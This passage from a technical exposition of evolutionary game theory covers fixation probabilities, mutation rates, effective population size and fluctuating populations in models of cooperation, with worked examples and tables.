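With two strategies we can check the approximation exactly. The number of defectors changes by at most one per step, so in the long run the population goes from i to i + 1 defectors as often as it goes back. Applying this balance to each neighbouring pair of states gives the share of time spent in every state. For N = 5 and r = 1.1 the results are:

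| Mutation probability μ | Share of time with both strategies present | Average share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 45.8% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 41.4% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 40.7% |
| Limit of rare mutation | 0% | 40.6% |

Even when one copy in 100 is a mutant, the simple formula is less than one percentage point off. Frequent mutation pushes each strategy's average share towards one half, because it adds members to whichever strategy is scarce. *Selection Mechanisms, Stationary Distributions, and Reversibility in Multiallelic Moran Models* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) uses the same balance to derive exact distributions for three versions of the Moran process. The distributions depend on whether selection acts on copying, on the choice of mate or on death.

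The mutation rate changes the shares but not which strategy is more common. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, show for a wide class of processes that cooperators are more abundant than defectors if

R(N − 2) + SN > TN + P(N − 2),

whatever the mutation rate and the intensity of selection. In the donation game this condition reduces to (N − 1)c + b < 0, which is never true, so defectors are always the more abundant.

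Mutation must be rarer in larger populations. *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites*, which applies the method to DNA that regulates genes, explains that the average wait between mutants must exceed the average time a mutant takes to take over or die out. Altrock and Traulsen give that time for equal fitness as N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)) steps. This is 28 steps at N = 10 and 518 at N = 100, so μ must be well below 1/28 and 1/518 respectively. For large N the bound is close to 1/(N ln N), the threshold that *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) uses.

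Most mutants die out quickly, which keeps this average low. McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, use a stricter rule of thumb, under which no new mutant should appear even during a slow, successful takeover. In the Moran process, μ must then be well below 1/90 at N = 10 and 1/9,900 at N = 100. The mutation rate must be far lower than either rule requires in games where each strategy does better when rare, because mixed populations in these games last for a time that grows exponentially with N.

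The method is now common in both genetics and game theory. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* uses the Boltzmann form to study how many genetic sequences come close to the highest possible fitness. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2026) combines fixation probabilities with long-run abundances for a donation game in which players can first signal that they intend to cooperate. In a well-mixed population, all eight possible strategies are equally common when selection is very weak, and defectors dominate when it is stronger.

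McCandlish and Stoltzfus caution that researchers often apply the method without checking its assumptions. Evolution in nature may often draw on existing variation, and they argue that rare mutation is a hypothesis to test in each case. The same caution applies to behaviour that spreads by imitation, since people may experiment much more often than genes mutate.

### How long a takeover takes

When both types have equal fitness, a single newcomer's type needs N(N − 1) steps on average to spread through the whole population, counting only the cases in which it succeeds. This is N − 1 generations of N steps each. The average is 20 steps in a population of five and 9,900 in a population of 100.

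Antal and Scheuring proved that a winning cooperator takes the same time on average as a winning defector, in any game and at any population size. This holds here even though selection works against the cooperator at every step. Each possible duration is also equally likely for both.

Their argument compares each history with a reversed one. Suppose a lone defector takes over a population of four, and the number of defectors goes 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4. Reversing the mixed states and then removing the last defector gives 3, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, a history in which a lone cooperator takes over, also in six steps. Both histories stay at two defectors for one step, with equal probability. The remaining steps make the defector's history r³ times as likely as the cooperator's, as in the earlier comparison of mirrored histories.

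This factor is the same for every pair of histories, whatever their length, so it makes takeovers by cooperators rarer without changing the proportions of short and long ones. Cooperators need an unusual run of luck to take over, and a slow advance would give selection more time to reverse it.

In a population of two, a takeover lasts two steps on average for any value of r, because each step has probability 1/2 of leaving only one type.

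A constant advantage hardly affects the duration in other small populations either:

| N | Average takeover, equal fitness | Average takeover, r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 90 | 88.8 |
| 100 | 9,900 | about 5,600 |

Altrock and Traulsen show that, to first order, weak selection changes the average duration of a takeover only if the payoff difference between the strategies depends on how common they are. In the donation game it does not, so the first-order change is zero. In large populations selection does speed up takeovers, and Antal and Scheuring show that the duration then grows like N ln N instead of N².

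In the limit of rare mutation, fixation probabilities determine how often we will find the population in each state, even if the two kinds of takeover differ in duration, because takeovers then occupy a negligible share of the time. Antal and Scheuring's argument that equal takeover times are necessary for this is therefore too strong in that limit. Equal times do help when mutation is merely uncommon, since neither kind of takeover then keeps the population in a mixed state for longer than the other.

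### How long the forecast takes to apply

The waits between successful mutants are much longer than the takeovers. With N = 10, r = 1.1 and μ = 0.0001, a takeover lasts about nine generations on average, while a spell of all-C lasts 6,800 and a spell of all-D 15,900. A population that starts in all-C has only about a 1.5% chance of switching to all-D within 100 generations, so over such a period its starting state predicts its composition far better than the 30% of time it spends in all-C in the long run.

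The influence of the starting state fades exponentially, falling to about 37% of its initial strength after 1/[Nμ(ρ_C + ρ_D)] generations, which is 4,700 in this example. That is 13 years if each individual copies another about once a day, or nearly 120,000 years with human generations of 25 years. In the second case, the benefit, cost, population size and mutation rate would all have to stay the same for that whole period.

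When the advantage is small, ρ_C and ρ_D add up to about 2/N, so the starting state matters for about 1/(2μ) generations, whatever the population size. Rarer mutation therefore makes the formula for the long-run shares more accurate, but the formula takes longer to apply. The shares are averages over time, or over many isolated populations of the same kind. If the long-run share of cooperators is 30%, a population of ten still has either ten cooperators or none at almost any moment, and hardly ever three.

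The effect of the starting state can fade sooner in a larger population. At N = 100, with the same advantage and mutation probability, it takes about 1,100 generations to fade, because defectors appear ten times as often and each still has a 9% chance of taking over. Once such a population is all-D, it takes nearly 14 million generations on average for a cooperator that takes over to appear.

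## Other rules of reproduction and the effective population size

In the Moran process, one individual at a time produces a single offspring. In some species a new generation replaces the old one all at once, and in others a few parents produce most of the young. These differences change the strength of drift, and so how small a population must be for drift to outweigh a given fitness advantage.

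### The Wright-Fisher process

In Wright's model, usually called the Wright-Fisher process, N newcomers replace the whole population in every generation. Each newcomer draws its parent independently, with probability proportional to fitness. If the population has i defectors, a newcomer is a defector with probability ir/(ir + N − i).

In a population of five with two defectors and r = 1.1, each newcomer is a defector with probability 0.423. All five newcomers are defectors with probability 0.423⁵, or 1.4%, and all five are cooperators with probability 6.4%. Either type can therefore fix in a single generation, whereas the Moran process would need at least three steps to fix defectors and two to fix cooperators.

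With one cooperator and one defector, the calculation is short. Both newcomers are defectors with probability r²/(1 + r)² and both are cooperators with probability 1/(1 + r)². Otherwise the population is mixed again and the draw repeats. So ρ_D = r²/(1 + r²), where the Moran process gives r/(1 + r). Larger populations have no exact formula, but replacing r with r² in the Moran formulas is a close approximation:

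**ρ_D ≈ (1 − r^(−2))/(1 − r^(−2N))** and **ρ_C ≈ (r² − 1)/(r^(2N) − 1).**

This is Kimura's diffusion formula with ln r in place of s. For N = 5 and r = 1.1 it gives 0.282 for a lone defector and 0.132 for a lone cooperator. Solving the equations for the four mixed states numerically gives 0.283 and 0.132. For r = 1.1 and other sizes:

| N | ρ_D, Wright-Fisher | ρ_C, Wright-Fisher | ρ_C/ρ_D, Wright-Fisher | ρ_C/ρ_D, Moran |
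|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.548 | 0.452 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.283 | 0.132 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.037 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Under the Wright-Fisher process, the ratio ρ_C/ρ_D is about r^(−2(N − 1)), so it is about the same in a population of five as in a Moran population of nine.

### Exact bounds

The Moran formula has a short proof that also shows why the Wright-Fisher process has no such formula. Keller and Uğurlu (2024), in *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs*, follow the quantity r^(−i), where i is the number of defectors. An active step changes i, but the average of r^(−i) after the step equals its value before. With one defector the quantity starts at r^(−1). It ends at r^(−N) if defectors take over and at 1 if they die out, so

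r^(−1) = ρ_D × r^(−N) + (1 − ρ_D),

which rearranges to the fixation formula.

The proof requires only that, in every arrangement of the population, the number of defectors is r times as likely to rise as to fall. This is true, for example, on a ring where each copy replaces one of its parent's two neighbours, because every border between a defector and a cooperator offers one way to gain a defector and one way to lose one, and the gain is r times as likely. Keller and Uğurlu prove the result for a wide range of such structures. Their proof closes a gap in the original proof of a 2005 theorem, which assumed that the number of mutants alone determines what can happen next. These results hold for constant fitness. If neighbours also play the donation game with one another, payoffs depend on who stands next to whom, and r is no longer constant.

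In the Wright-Fisher process, no single base keeps the average constant in every state. Chumley, Aydogmus and colleagues (2016), in *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model*, use one base for which the average never rises and another for which it never falls. These give a lower and an upper bound on ρ_D. For constant r, both have the form

(1 − e^(−2k))/(1 − e^(−2Nk)),

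with k = 1 − 1/r for the lower bound and k = r − 1 for the upper. At r = 1.1 a lone defector's chance is between 0.278 and 0.287 in a population of five, and between 0.166 and 0.181 in a population of 100.

The method also works when r varies, as long as one strategy is fitter in every mixture. The smallest r then gives the lower bound and the largest r gives the upper bound. In the donation game with N = 5, b = 3, c = 1, β = 0.1 and linear fitness, r ranges from 1.156 to 1.194, so ρ_D must lie between 0.319 and 0.376.

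Chumley and colleagues also prove that as N grows, a lone defector's chance of fixation approaches the positive solution π of π = 1 − e^(−rπ). For r = 1.1, this is 17.6%, compared with 9.1% in the Moran process. In their simulations of one game with N = 1,000, a lone mutant's type died out with probability 0.579, compared with a predicted limit of 0.577.

### Why the advantage counts twice

In both processes a rare defector leaves on average r times as many offspring as a cooperator, but the variance in offspring number differs. With equal fitness, this variance is 1 − 1/N in the Wright-Fisher process. In the Moran process it is about 2 over a lifetime, because some individuals live much longer than others and keep reproducing. Random drift is therefore about twice as strong in the Moran process, relative to the same fitness advantage.

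Haldane's formula expresses this in general. In a large population, a lone individual with a small advantage s takes over with probability

**2s/σ²,**

where σ² is the variance in offspring number. It gives 2s for the Wright-Fisher process and s for the Moran process.

Boenkost and colleagues prove the formula for populations in which each individual receives a random weight in every generation, and each member of the next generation draws its parent with probability proportional to the parent's weight. The model is meant for organisms that multiply during a season, after which only N of the offspring survive. The variance σ² is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. If all weights are equal, σ² is 1 and the model is the Wright-Fisher process. If the weights follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, σ² is 2,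 as in the Moran process.

### Effective population size

The effective population size, Ne, measures a population's drift by the size of the idealised population that would match it, which is usually a Wright-Fisher population. If a fraction x of such a population defects and fitness is equal, the fraction in the next generation has a variance of x(1 − x)/N. Molina and Earn (2017), in *On selection in finite populations*, give the corresponding variance for any rule that treats equally fit individuals alike. In terms of fractions it is σ²x(1 − x)/(N − 1), and equating the two gives

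**Ne = (N − 1)/σ².**

A Moran population of ten therefore has an effective size of about five. Eldon and Wakeley (2008) express this as a time in *Expected time to coalescence and FST under a skewed offspring distribution*. Going back in time, the ancestral lines of two individuals meet on a time scale of N²/2 steps, or N/2 generations, in the Moran process, compared with N generations in the Wright-Fisher process.

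For a small advantage, the relative chance of a cooperator is then

ρ_C/ρ_D ≈ e^(−2Ne × s).

Chance decides most contests if 2Ne × s is well below 1. In the Moran process, this means N must be well below 1/s, as before. In the Wright-Fisher process, N must be well below 1/(2s). For a 1% advantage, 1/s is 100 and 1/(2s) is 50.

### Unequal families

Suppose that in each generation of a population of 100, ten individuals chosen at random have ten offspring each and the other 90 have none. The average is one offspring each, but the variance is 9, so Ne is 99/9 = 11. If defectors are 1% more likely to be among the ten, a lone defector takes over about 1.11 times as often as a neutral individual, and a lone cooperator 0.89 times as often. In an ordinary Wright-Fisher population of 100, these ratios are 2.28 and 0.32.

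Some marine animals may come close to this. Eldon and Wakeley point to species that release eggs and sperm into the water and lose most of their young early in life. These species have very large populations but little genetic variation. In Eldon and Wakeley's model, which geneticists have applied to data from Pacific oysters, one random parent produces several offspring at once, which replace randomly chosen others. If N is 100 and each parent has ten offspring at a time, the effective size is 9.

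Haldane's formula can also fail when some families are very large. In an example based on one by Boenkost and colleagues, a random individual in a population of 10,000 parents about 10% of the next generation, and the others share the rest equally. The variance in offspring number is about 101. For s = 0.1%, Haldane's formula gives a takeover chance of 0.00002, a fifth of the neutral 1/N, although an advantage cannot make takeover less likely than it would be by luck alone. The formula assumes that the population is large relative to the advantage, but here Ne is only about 99 and 2Ne × s is 0.2, so the true chance is about 0.00011, close to neutral.

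Effective population size leaves out some of the effects of unequal family sizes. Molina and Earn note that models with the same mean change and variance as the Wright-Fisher process can have very different fixation times and substantially different fixation probabilities. To first order in s, however, only the variance matters.

### What unequal families mean for cooperation

With a constant advantage, unequal family sizes weaken selection against cooperators. In the donation game, they can help cooperators more than a reduction in the actual population size does, because the defectors' payoff advantage, c + b/(N − 1), depends on the actual number of individuals N, not the effective size. If help is free (c = 0), b = 3 and β = 0.1, a cooperator in the Moran process has 74% of a defector's chance of fixation at any population size. In the population of 100 with an effective size of 11, it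 has about 94%, because each rival gains little from the cooperator's help and drift is strong.

The effect is reversed for strategies that are advantageous only once they are fairly common. Sabin Lessard's work on skewed family sizes concerns strategies like tit-for-tat, which the one-third law covers. The third in that law comes from tracing the ancestry of three individuals. If families are small, the lines of descent merge two at a time, and each of the three possible pairs is equally likely to merge first. If one family can fill a sizeable part of the population, all three lines may merge at once. If this happens with probability m, an invader meets its own type in only (1 − m)/3 of its encounters on average, and tit-for-tat must become advantageous at a lower frequency for selection to favour it.

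With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), tit-for-tat does better than constant defection above a frequency of 1/(2n − 3) in a game of n rounds. In the ordinary case the limit is one third, so the game must last more than three rounds. If m is 0.4, the limit falls to one fifth, so the game must last more than four rounds.

These results assume that N is fixed. If the population size can change, a large variance in offspring number can favour cooperators, according to *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* (2022).

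### Bottlenecks

A population that is briefly small loses much of its variation in that time, and later growth does not restore it. The drift in a Wright-Fisher generation of size N is proportional to 1/N, so over several generations the effective size follows from the average of these reciprocals:

1/Ne = average of 1/N over the generations.

Suppose that a population has 1,000 members for nine generations and 10 in the tenth, and that this cycle repeats. The reciprocals of the sizes add up to 9 × 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.109, so their average is 0.0109. The effective size is 1/0.0109, or about 92, although the population has 901 members on average. The small generation accounts for 92% of the drift. The rule is an approximation. Multiplying together the fractions of variation that remain after each of the ten generations gives an effective size of 88.

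If defectors have a 0.5% fitness advantage, a lone cooperator in a Wright-Fisher population with a constant size of 1,000 is about 0.005% as likely to take over as a lone defector. With the repeated bottleneck, it is roughly 40% as likely.

### When imitators almost never copy the worse-paid

No reduction in population size helps cooperators if the advantage itself is very large. With the Fermi rule for imitation, r grows without limit as β rises. In a population of two, where a lone cooperator's chance is 1/(1 + r), the results for b = 3 and c = 1 are:

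| Selection intensity β | r | ρ_C at N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 55 | 0.018 |
| 3 | about 163,000 | 0.000006 |

At β = 1 the advantage s is about 54 and 1/s is about 0.02, so no population is small relative to 1/s. One change still decides the contest, but it is almost certain to be the cooperator copying the defector.

Traulsen and Hauert consider the limit in which β goes to infinity. Only the order of the payoffs then matters, so any positive cost has the same effect. Cooperators never take over unless they make up the whole population at the start.

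Chance still matters in this limit when payoffs are equal. Traulsen and Hauert describe a public goods game, in which members of a group can contribute to a common pool that grows and is then shared equally. They add a third strategy, the loner, who stays out for a small fixed payoff. Defectors displace cooperators, and loners displace defectors. A lone cooperator among loners has nobody to play with and earns the same as they do, so it is as likely to gain an imitator as to disappear. If it gains one, the two cooperators can play together and earn more than the loners. With rare mutation, a population of any size spends a quarter of its time as all cooperators, a quarter as all defectors and half as all loners. Without loners, it would spend nearly all its time as all defectors.

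If some cooperators also give up some of their payoff to fine defectors, a larger population is better for cooperation. The population consists entirely of these punishers for a share (N + 2)/(N + 8) of the time, which is 54% at N = 5 and 94% at N = 100. Nobody defects in such a population, so a cooperator who does not punish earns the same as the rest and takes over with the neutral probability of 1/N. Drift takes longer to remove punishers when there are more of them.

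### What holds under any reasonable rule

Biologists seldom know exactly how reproduction works in a real population, so Molina and Earn ask what follows from a few general conditions. Their class of selection processes covers any rule for a population of fixed size that meets three of them:

- Whenever both types are present, the fitter one, and only the fitter one, is expected to increase in number at the next step.
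- From every mixed population there is some chance of eventually reaching a uniform one.
- Uniform populations stay uniform, because there is no mutation.

The Moran and Wright-Fisher processes meet the conditions, as does a version of Eldon and Wakeley's model that includes selection. Molina and Earn also examine a broad family of models that Lessard and Ladret introduced in 2007. Some of these fail the second condition because each type replaces only its own members, so the mixture of types never changes.

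Under every rule in the class, a type has a fixation probability below its initial share if it is never fitter than its rival and is less fit in at least one mixture that the population can reach. The proof uses the expected number of cooperators, which starts at 1 and can only fall because defectors are always fitter. The final number is either N or zero, so its expected value is N × ρ_C. This value is less than 1, so ρ_C is less than 1/N. The same argument shows that ρ_D is greater than 1/N. It holds for any strength of selection, and also if payoffs vary at random from one encounter to the next.

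In the earlier example, where helping earns the helper 0.07 and its partner 1, the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors is the same in every mixture of the two. The direction of selection therefore reverses between population sizes of 15 and 16 under every rule in the class, provided that fitness rises with payoff.

The theorem does not determine how far ρ_C falls below 1/N, and fixation probabilities can differ even when long-term growth rates are the same. Molina and Earn cite work showing this for a mutation that produces more offspring and one that shortens the time between generations.

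In a partial converse, Molina and Earn show that if a type is fitter than its rival in even one mixture, they can construct a process in the class that gives it a better chance of fixation than under neutral drift, from any mixed starting population. Tit-for-tat can be fitter than constant defection once it has a few players, so whether selection favours it can depend on how individuals reproduce. A cooperator in the donation game is less fit than a defector in every mixture, and no rule in the class can raise its chance of fixation to 1/N.

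## Populations whose size or environment fluctuates

Demographic noise, which is chance in who is born and who dies, can favour cooperators when the population size varies, but cannot do so alone when the size is fixed. *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection* (Constable, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) lets the number of individuals change and shows that demographic noise can make a lone cooperator more likely to take over than a lone defector. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) holds the number fixed and states that demographic noise alone cannot favour cooperation. With a fixed population size N, demographic noise is the same thing as drift, which weakens selection against cooperators but never reverses it.

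### What a fixed population size rules out

The previous section's proof that ρ_C is below 1/N and ρ_D above it relies on three assumptions:

- The population has the same size whichever type wins, so a lone cooperator and a lone defector have the same neutral benchmark, 1/N.
- Whenever one type gains a member, the other loses one. A type's share of the population therefore always changes in step with its number.
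- In every mixture, the expected number of defectors rises from one step to the next.

The first assumption fails if cooperation allows more individuals to live in the same place. The second fails whenever births and deaths do not come in pairs. The third can fail even when the population size is fixed, if payoffs vary at random and the same random event affects everyone.

### Cooperators that enlarge the population

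Some cooperators help by producing or saving resources, so that a habitat supports more individuals when more of them cooperate. Houchmandzadeh and Vallade (2012), in *Selection for altruism through random drift in variable size populations*, extend the Moran process to this case. An all-defector population has N_D members, and an all-cooperator population has a larger number, N_C. Between these limits, births and deaths happen separately:

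- Births become more frequent as the number of cooperators grows, and stop when the population reaches N_C. The newborn is a copy of an individual chosen at random.
- Deaths become more frequent as the number of defectors grows, and stop when the population has shrunk to N_D. A given cooperator is r times as likely to die as a given defector.

Both types benefit equally from the extra room, and defectors survive better. If we leave out chance, cooperators always disappear.

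Chance can help cooperators. Suppose first that r = 1. All individuals alive at any moment are then equally likely to be the ancestor of the final population, by the surname argument from the first section. If N_D is 90 and N_C is 100, a lone cooperator appears in a population of 90 and takes over with probability 1/90, or 1.11%. A lone defector appears in a population of 100 and takes over with probability 1/100, or 1%. The cooperator has the better chance because it starts as a larger share of a smaller population.

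A small advantage s for defectors lowers the cooperator's probability by about s/2 and raises the defector's by about s/2. The cooperator therefore remains the more likely of the two to take over if

**s < 1/N_D − 1/N_C.**

In the example, the limit is 0.11%. Houchmandzadeh and Vallade's fuller analysis gives almost the same condition, Ns < ΔN/N, where N is the average of the two population sizes and ΔN is the difference between them. Their numerical solutions of the model for all-cooperator populations of 100 to 150 agreed closely with this condition.

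A defector advantage of 0.11% is very small, and the limit is even lower in larger populations. For the same proportional increase in population size, the limit is about 1.1% when cooperation enlarges the population from 9 to 10, and 0.0011% when it does so from 9,000 to 10,000. Cooperators can overcome a large disadvantage only in tiny populations that grow a great deal. With N_D = 5 and N_C = 10, the condition gives a limit of 10%, although the approximation is rough at that size.

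Even when ρ_C is above ρ_D in this model, ρ_C is below 1/N_D, the neutral benchmark for the population that the cooperator enters. A birth leaves the cooperators' expected share unchanged, and a death lowers it whenever r is above 1. The proof for a fixed population size therefore also works here if their expected number is replaced by their expected share.

### A public good that speeds reproduction

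Constable and colleagues found the same effect in a more detailed model. Producers release a substance that helps everyone reproduce, as some yeast cells release an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell. The substance decays over time, and crowding causes deaths. Making the substance slightly lowers producers' basic birth rate, which gives non-producers, the defectors, an advantage of about s.

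In the notation above, a lone producer is more likely to take over than a lone non-producer if

**s < ln(N_C/N_D)/N_D.**

Their approximation also implies a simple formula for the ratio of the two probabilities:

ρ_C/ρ_D ≈ (N_C/N_D) × e^(−sN_D).

The exponential is what selection alone would produce in a population that stayed at N_D. The new factor, N_C/N_D, is the ratio of the two neutral benchmarks. The table shows the effect for a 1% advantage if cooperation doubles the population:

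| N_D | N_C | ρ_C/ρ_D if the size stayed at N_D | ρ_C/ρ_D if cooperation doubles the size | Largest advantage that cooperators can overcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 100 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.69% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00009 | 0.069% |

Doubling the population at most doubles the ratio, which helps little if selection has already made the ratio tiny. Larger increases raise the limit only slowly, because it grows with the logarithm of the factor by which the population grows. If cooperation made a population of 100 ten times larger, the limit would be 2.3%.

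Constable and colleagues checked the condition against 2,000 simulated runs for each setting, and it predicted the results well. They conclude that if everyone mixes freely, the reversal occurs only in a very small population. A population that small is unrealistic for a yeast culture, so they expect non-producers to take over there.

They describe the effect as a push in favour of producers that comes from random fluctuations and acts on the number of producers. Suppose that N_D is 100, N_C is 200 and both types are equally fit. When half the individuals are producers, the population settles at about 133, including 67 producers. If chance moves the producers' share to 60%, the population grows to 143, with 86 producers. If the share moves to 40%, the population shrinks to 125, with 50 producers. The average of 86 and 50 is 68, so the expected number of producers has risen by about one, although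 their expected share is still 50%.

### Equal starts and the supply of mutants

The advantage from a larger population depends on comparing a lone cooperator among N_D individuals with a lone defector among N_C. Constable and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears if the population starts with equal numbers of both types. The two types are then equally likely to take over if they have equal fitness, but any fitness advantage makes defectors more likely to take over, however much cooperators would enlarge the population. Constable and colleagues compare this with the older ecological idea that frequent disturbance favours organisms that reproduce quickly, while stable conditions favour those that can live at high density.

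The long-run outcome also depends on how often mutants arise. If each individual is equally likely to mutate, an all-cooperator population of 200 produces twice as many new defectors as an all-defector population of 100 produces new cooperators. With equal fitness, each of those defectors is half as likely to take over as each of those cooperators, so the two effects cancel and the population spends half its time in each state. Any advantage for defectors then makes the population spend more time in the all-defector state. Accounting for mutation multiplies the ratio in the formula above by N_D/N_C, which leaves e^(−sN_D), the same as if cooperation did not enlarge the population.

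Cooperators keep their advantage if newcomers arrive at the same rate regardless of population size, for example as occasional migrants. Constable and colleagues mention the mutation problem but analyze only the chance that a single newcomer takes over.

Producers gain a larger advantage if many small patches exchange migrants rarely, because a patch of producers has more members and so sends out more migrants. With very many patches, the condition for producers becomes N_C × ρ_C > N_D × ρ_D, which doubles the disadvantage they can overcome, from 0.69% to 1.4% when N_D = 100 and N_C = 200. If individuals move between patches often, the patches behave like one large population and the reversal disappears.

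### Habitats that change on their own

A population's size can also change for reasons unrelated to cooperation, such as a varying food supply. *Dynamics of fluctuating populations in multi-state switching environments* (Mobilia, 2026) models two strains of microbe that compete for the same food. One strain's fitness is 2% lower than the other's in every mixture, so it is in the same position as cooperators with a constant disadvantage. The carrying capacity, the number of individuals the habitat can support, switches at random between several levels.

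The effect depends on how quickly the habitat changes compared with selection, which takes about 1/s generations, or 50 for a 2% fitness difference. If the habitat changes much more slowly than that, one strain usually takes over before the first change, so the slower strain's chance of fixation is the Moran formula averaged over the population sizes the habitat supports. If the habitat changes much faster, the population behaves as if its size were constant at the harmonic mean of those sizes, as it does under repeated bottlenecks.

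Mobilia's formulas give the following chances of a takeover by the slower strain, if it starts with half the population and the habitat spends equal time at each level:

| Levels of the carrying capacity | Slow changes | Fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always 250 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 50 and 450 | 19.3% | 28.7% |
| 50, 250 and 450 | 15.4% | 23.9% |
| 50, 150, 250, 350 and 450 | 13.4% | 19.6% |
| 50, 70 and 450 | 23.9% | 30.4% |

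The first four habitats all have an average carrying capacity of 250, but the slower strain is two to four times as likely to reach fixation when the capacity varies. In a population of constant size N, its chance of fixation falls exponentially with N, as *Evolution of a Fluctuating Population in a Randomly Switching Environment* (2017) also notes, so the periods when the population is small contribute most to that chance. Intermediate carrying capacities reduce the benefit unless they are low. Mobilia's simulations, with 100,000 runs per setting, agreed well with the formulas.

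In every case in the table, the slower strain's chance of fixation is below 50%, its initial share of the population. When the habitat changes independently of the population's composition, the fluctuations weaken selection but do not reverse it.

Earlier work on switching habitats also considers a slower strain that produces a public good. In *Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics of a Population with Randomly Switching Carrying Capacity* (2017), the good speeds up the whole population's reproduction, and the population behaves as if every carrying capacity were multiplied by 1 + q, where q grows with the benefit. *Population Dynamics in a Changing Environment* (2020) shows that this is approximately the same as multiplying the producers' disadvantage by 1 + q. For instance, if the good raises a population's effective size from 100 to 150, the chance that a strain with a 2% disadvantage takes over,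 starting from half the population, falls from 27% to 18%.

Houchmandzadeh and Vallade found that enlarging the population helps cooperators, whereas in the studies of switching habitats it harms them. These results are compatible because the starting populations differ. The studies of switching habitats start with a given mix of cooperators and defectors, and a larger population makes selection against cooperators more effective. Houchmandzadeh and Vallade compare a lone cooperator among defectors with a lone defector among cooperators, and a larger population protects the established cooperators from the defector.

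### Variable numbers of offspring

Cooperators can also gain from noise when both types have the same carrying capacity. In *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large*, individuals play the donation game and defectors have more offspring on average, but that number also varies more for defectors.

When the population size can change, random variation in a type's numbers lowers its expected share. Suppose a population has 50 cooperators and 50 defectors, and the defectors are equally likely to gain or lose ten members while the number of cooperators stays the same. The defectors' share becomes either 60/110 (54.5%) or 40/90 (44.4%). The average is 49.5%, so they lose share on average even though their expected number has not changed. If the population size were fixed at 100, the same gain or loss would produce shares of 60% and 40%, which average 50%.

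In the model, the cost c of cooperating gives defectors an advantage of βc in the average number of offspring per unit of time. Their variance is higher by δ₂ × βc. The parameter δ₂ is the extra variance that comes with each extra expected offspring. If the carrying capacity is M, the additional variance reduces the defectors' growth in share by δ₂ × βc/M. This outweighs their advantage if

**δ₂ > M.**

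If a fraction p of the population cooperates at the start, the probability that cooperators take over is approximately

p + βc(δ₂ − M) × p(1 − p)/[(δ₁ + 1)B],

where B is the basic birth rate and δ₁ is the ratio of variance to mean in the number of offspring without the game. When δ₂ is above M, a higher cost c raises the cooperators' chance of fixation, because it increases the defectors' variance along with their average.

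If individuals give birth to one offspring at a time at random moments, δ₂ is 1 and the reversal cannot happen in any realistic population. The reversal requires large litters, and higher payoffs must make the litters larger but less frequent. In one simulated example, B is 2, δ₁ is 6, δ₂ is 140, c is 1 and β is 0.001, so an average individual has 0.4 litters of five offspring per unit of time. Compared with a cooperator, a defector has litters that are about 1.3% larger and 1.3% less frequent, which gives it 0.05% more offspring on average and a variance about 1.2% higher.

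The resulting effect is tiny, partly because selection is weak in this example and partly because a large basic variance makes all outcomes more random. According to the formula, cooperators that start out equal in number to defectors take over with probability 50.07% if M is 100 and 49.89% if M is 200. Simulations agreed with the formula, though measuring such small differences took 50 million runs per setting.

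The threshold is lower if a population starts small and grows slowly, because one type may take over before the population reaches its carrying capacity. Cooperators then benefit if δ₂ is above the initial number of individuals. For example, if the population starts with 20 individuals, δ₂ must be above 20 for cooperators to benefit, however large the population could become.

This mechanism differs from the one in the model of Constable and colleagues, where births come one at a time and producers benefit because they live in larger populations. It also differs from the effect of unequal family sizes at a fixed N, where the variance is the same for both types and ρ_C remains smaller than ρ_D.

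### Random payoffs shared by everyone

Wang and colleagues keep N fixed and make the payoffs random instead. At each step of a Moran process with exponential fitness, a random event such as a good or bad harvest changes the payoffs for the whole population. The event may affect cooperators and defectors differently, but it does not change average payoffs in the long run.

Such events favour whichever type is rarer. Suppose events double cooperators' fitness relative to defectors' in half of all steps and halve it in the other half. If 10% of individuals cooperate, the next parent has an 18.2% chance of being a cooperator after a doubling and a 5.3% chance after a halving. The average is 11.7%, above cooperators' 10% share. If half the population cooperates, the average is 50%. If 90% cooperate, it is 88.3%, so the events favour defectors.

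Defectors can therefore be expected to decline in number when cooperators are rare, even if defectors have the higher average payoff in every mixture. This is consistent with Molina and Earn's theorem, whose condition concerns the type expected to increase in number. In this model, that type need not be the one with the higher average payoff.

The events help cooperators while they are rare and harm them once they are common, so ρ_C can exceed ρ_D only if the events have a stronger effect when cooperators are rare. Let V_rare be the variance of ln r when almost everyone defects, and let V_common be the variance when almost everyone cooperates. For the average payoffs of a donation game, Wang and colleagues' condition for ρ_C > ρ_D becomes

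**V_rare − V_common > 12βc.**

Since βc is approximately the defectors' average advantage, a 1% advantage requires a difference of 0.12. If the events have no effect when cooperators are common, a typical event must change relative fitness by a factor of about 1.4 when cooperators are rare. For a 10% advantage, the factor is about 3. Exact calculations by Wang and colleagues for N = 100 and β = 0.1 confirm that noise of this strength can raise ρ_C above ρ_D.

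Weaker noise may make both types more likely to fix than a neutral mutant, whose fixation probability is 1/N. If V_common is zero and selection is weak, ρ_C exceeds 1/N once V_rare exceeds about 6.7βc, but it does not overtake ρ_D until V_rare reaches 12βc. Between these values, both probabilities exceed 1/N.

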